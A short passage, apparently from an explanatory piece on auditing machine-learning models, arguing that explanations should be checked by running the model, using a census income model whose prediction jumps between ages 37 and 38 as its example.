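The auditor should also test explanations by running the model, not just by looking at charts, because the data scientists who relied on charts missed most of the planted errors. In the census model, changing one person's age from 37 to 38 and nothing else would show the jump in the predicted chance of a high income. A 38-year-old could object to that jump without seeing the model's numbers.
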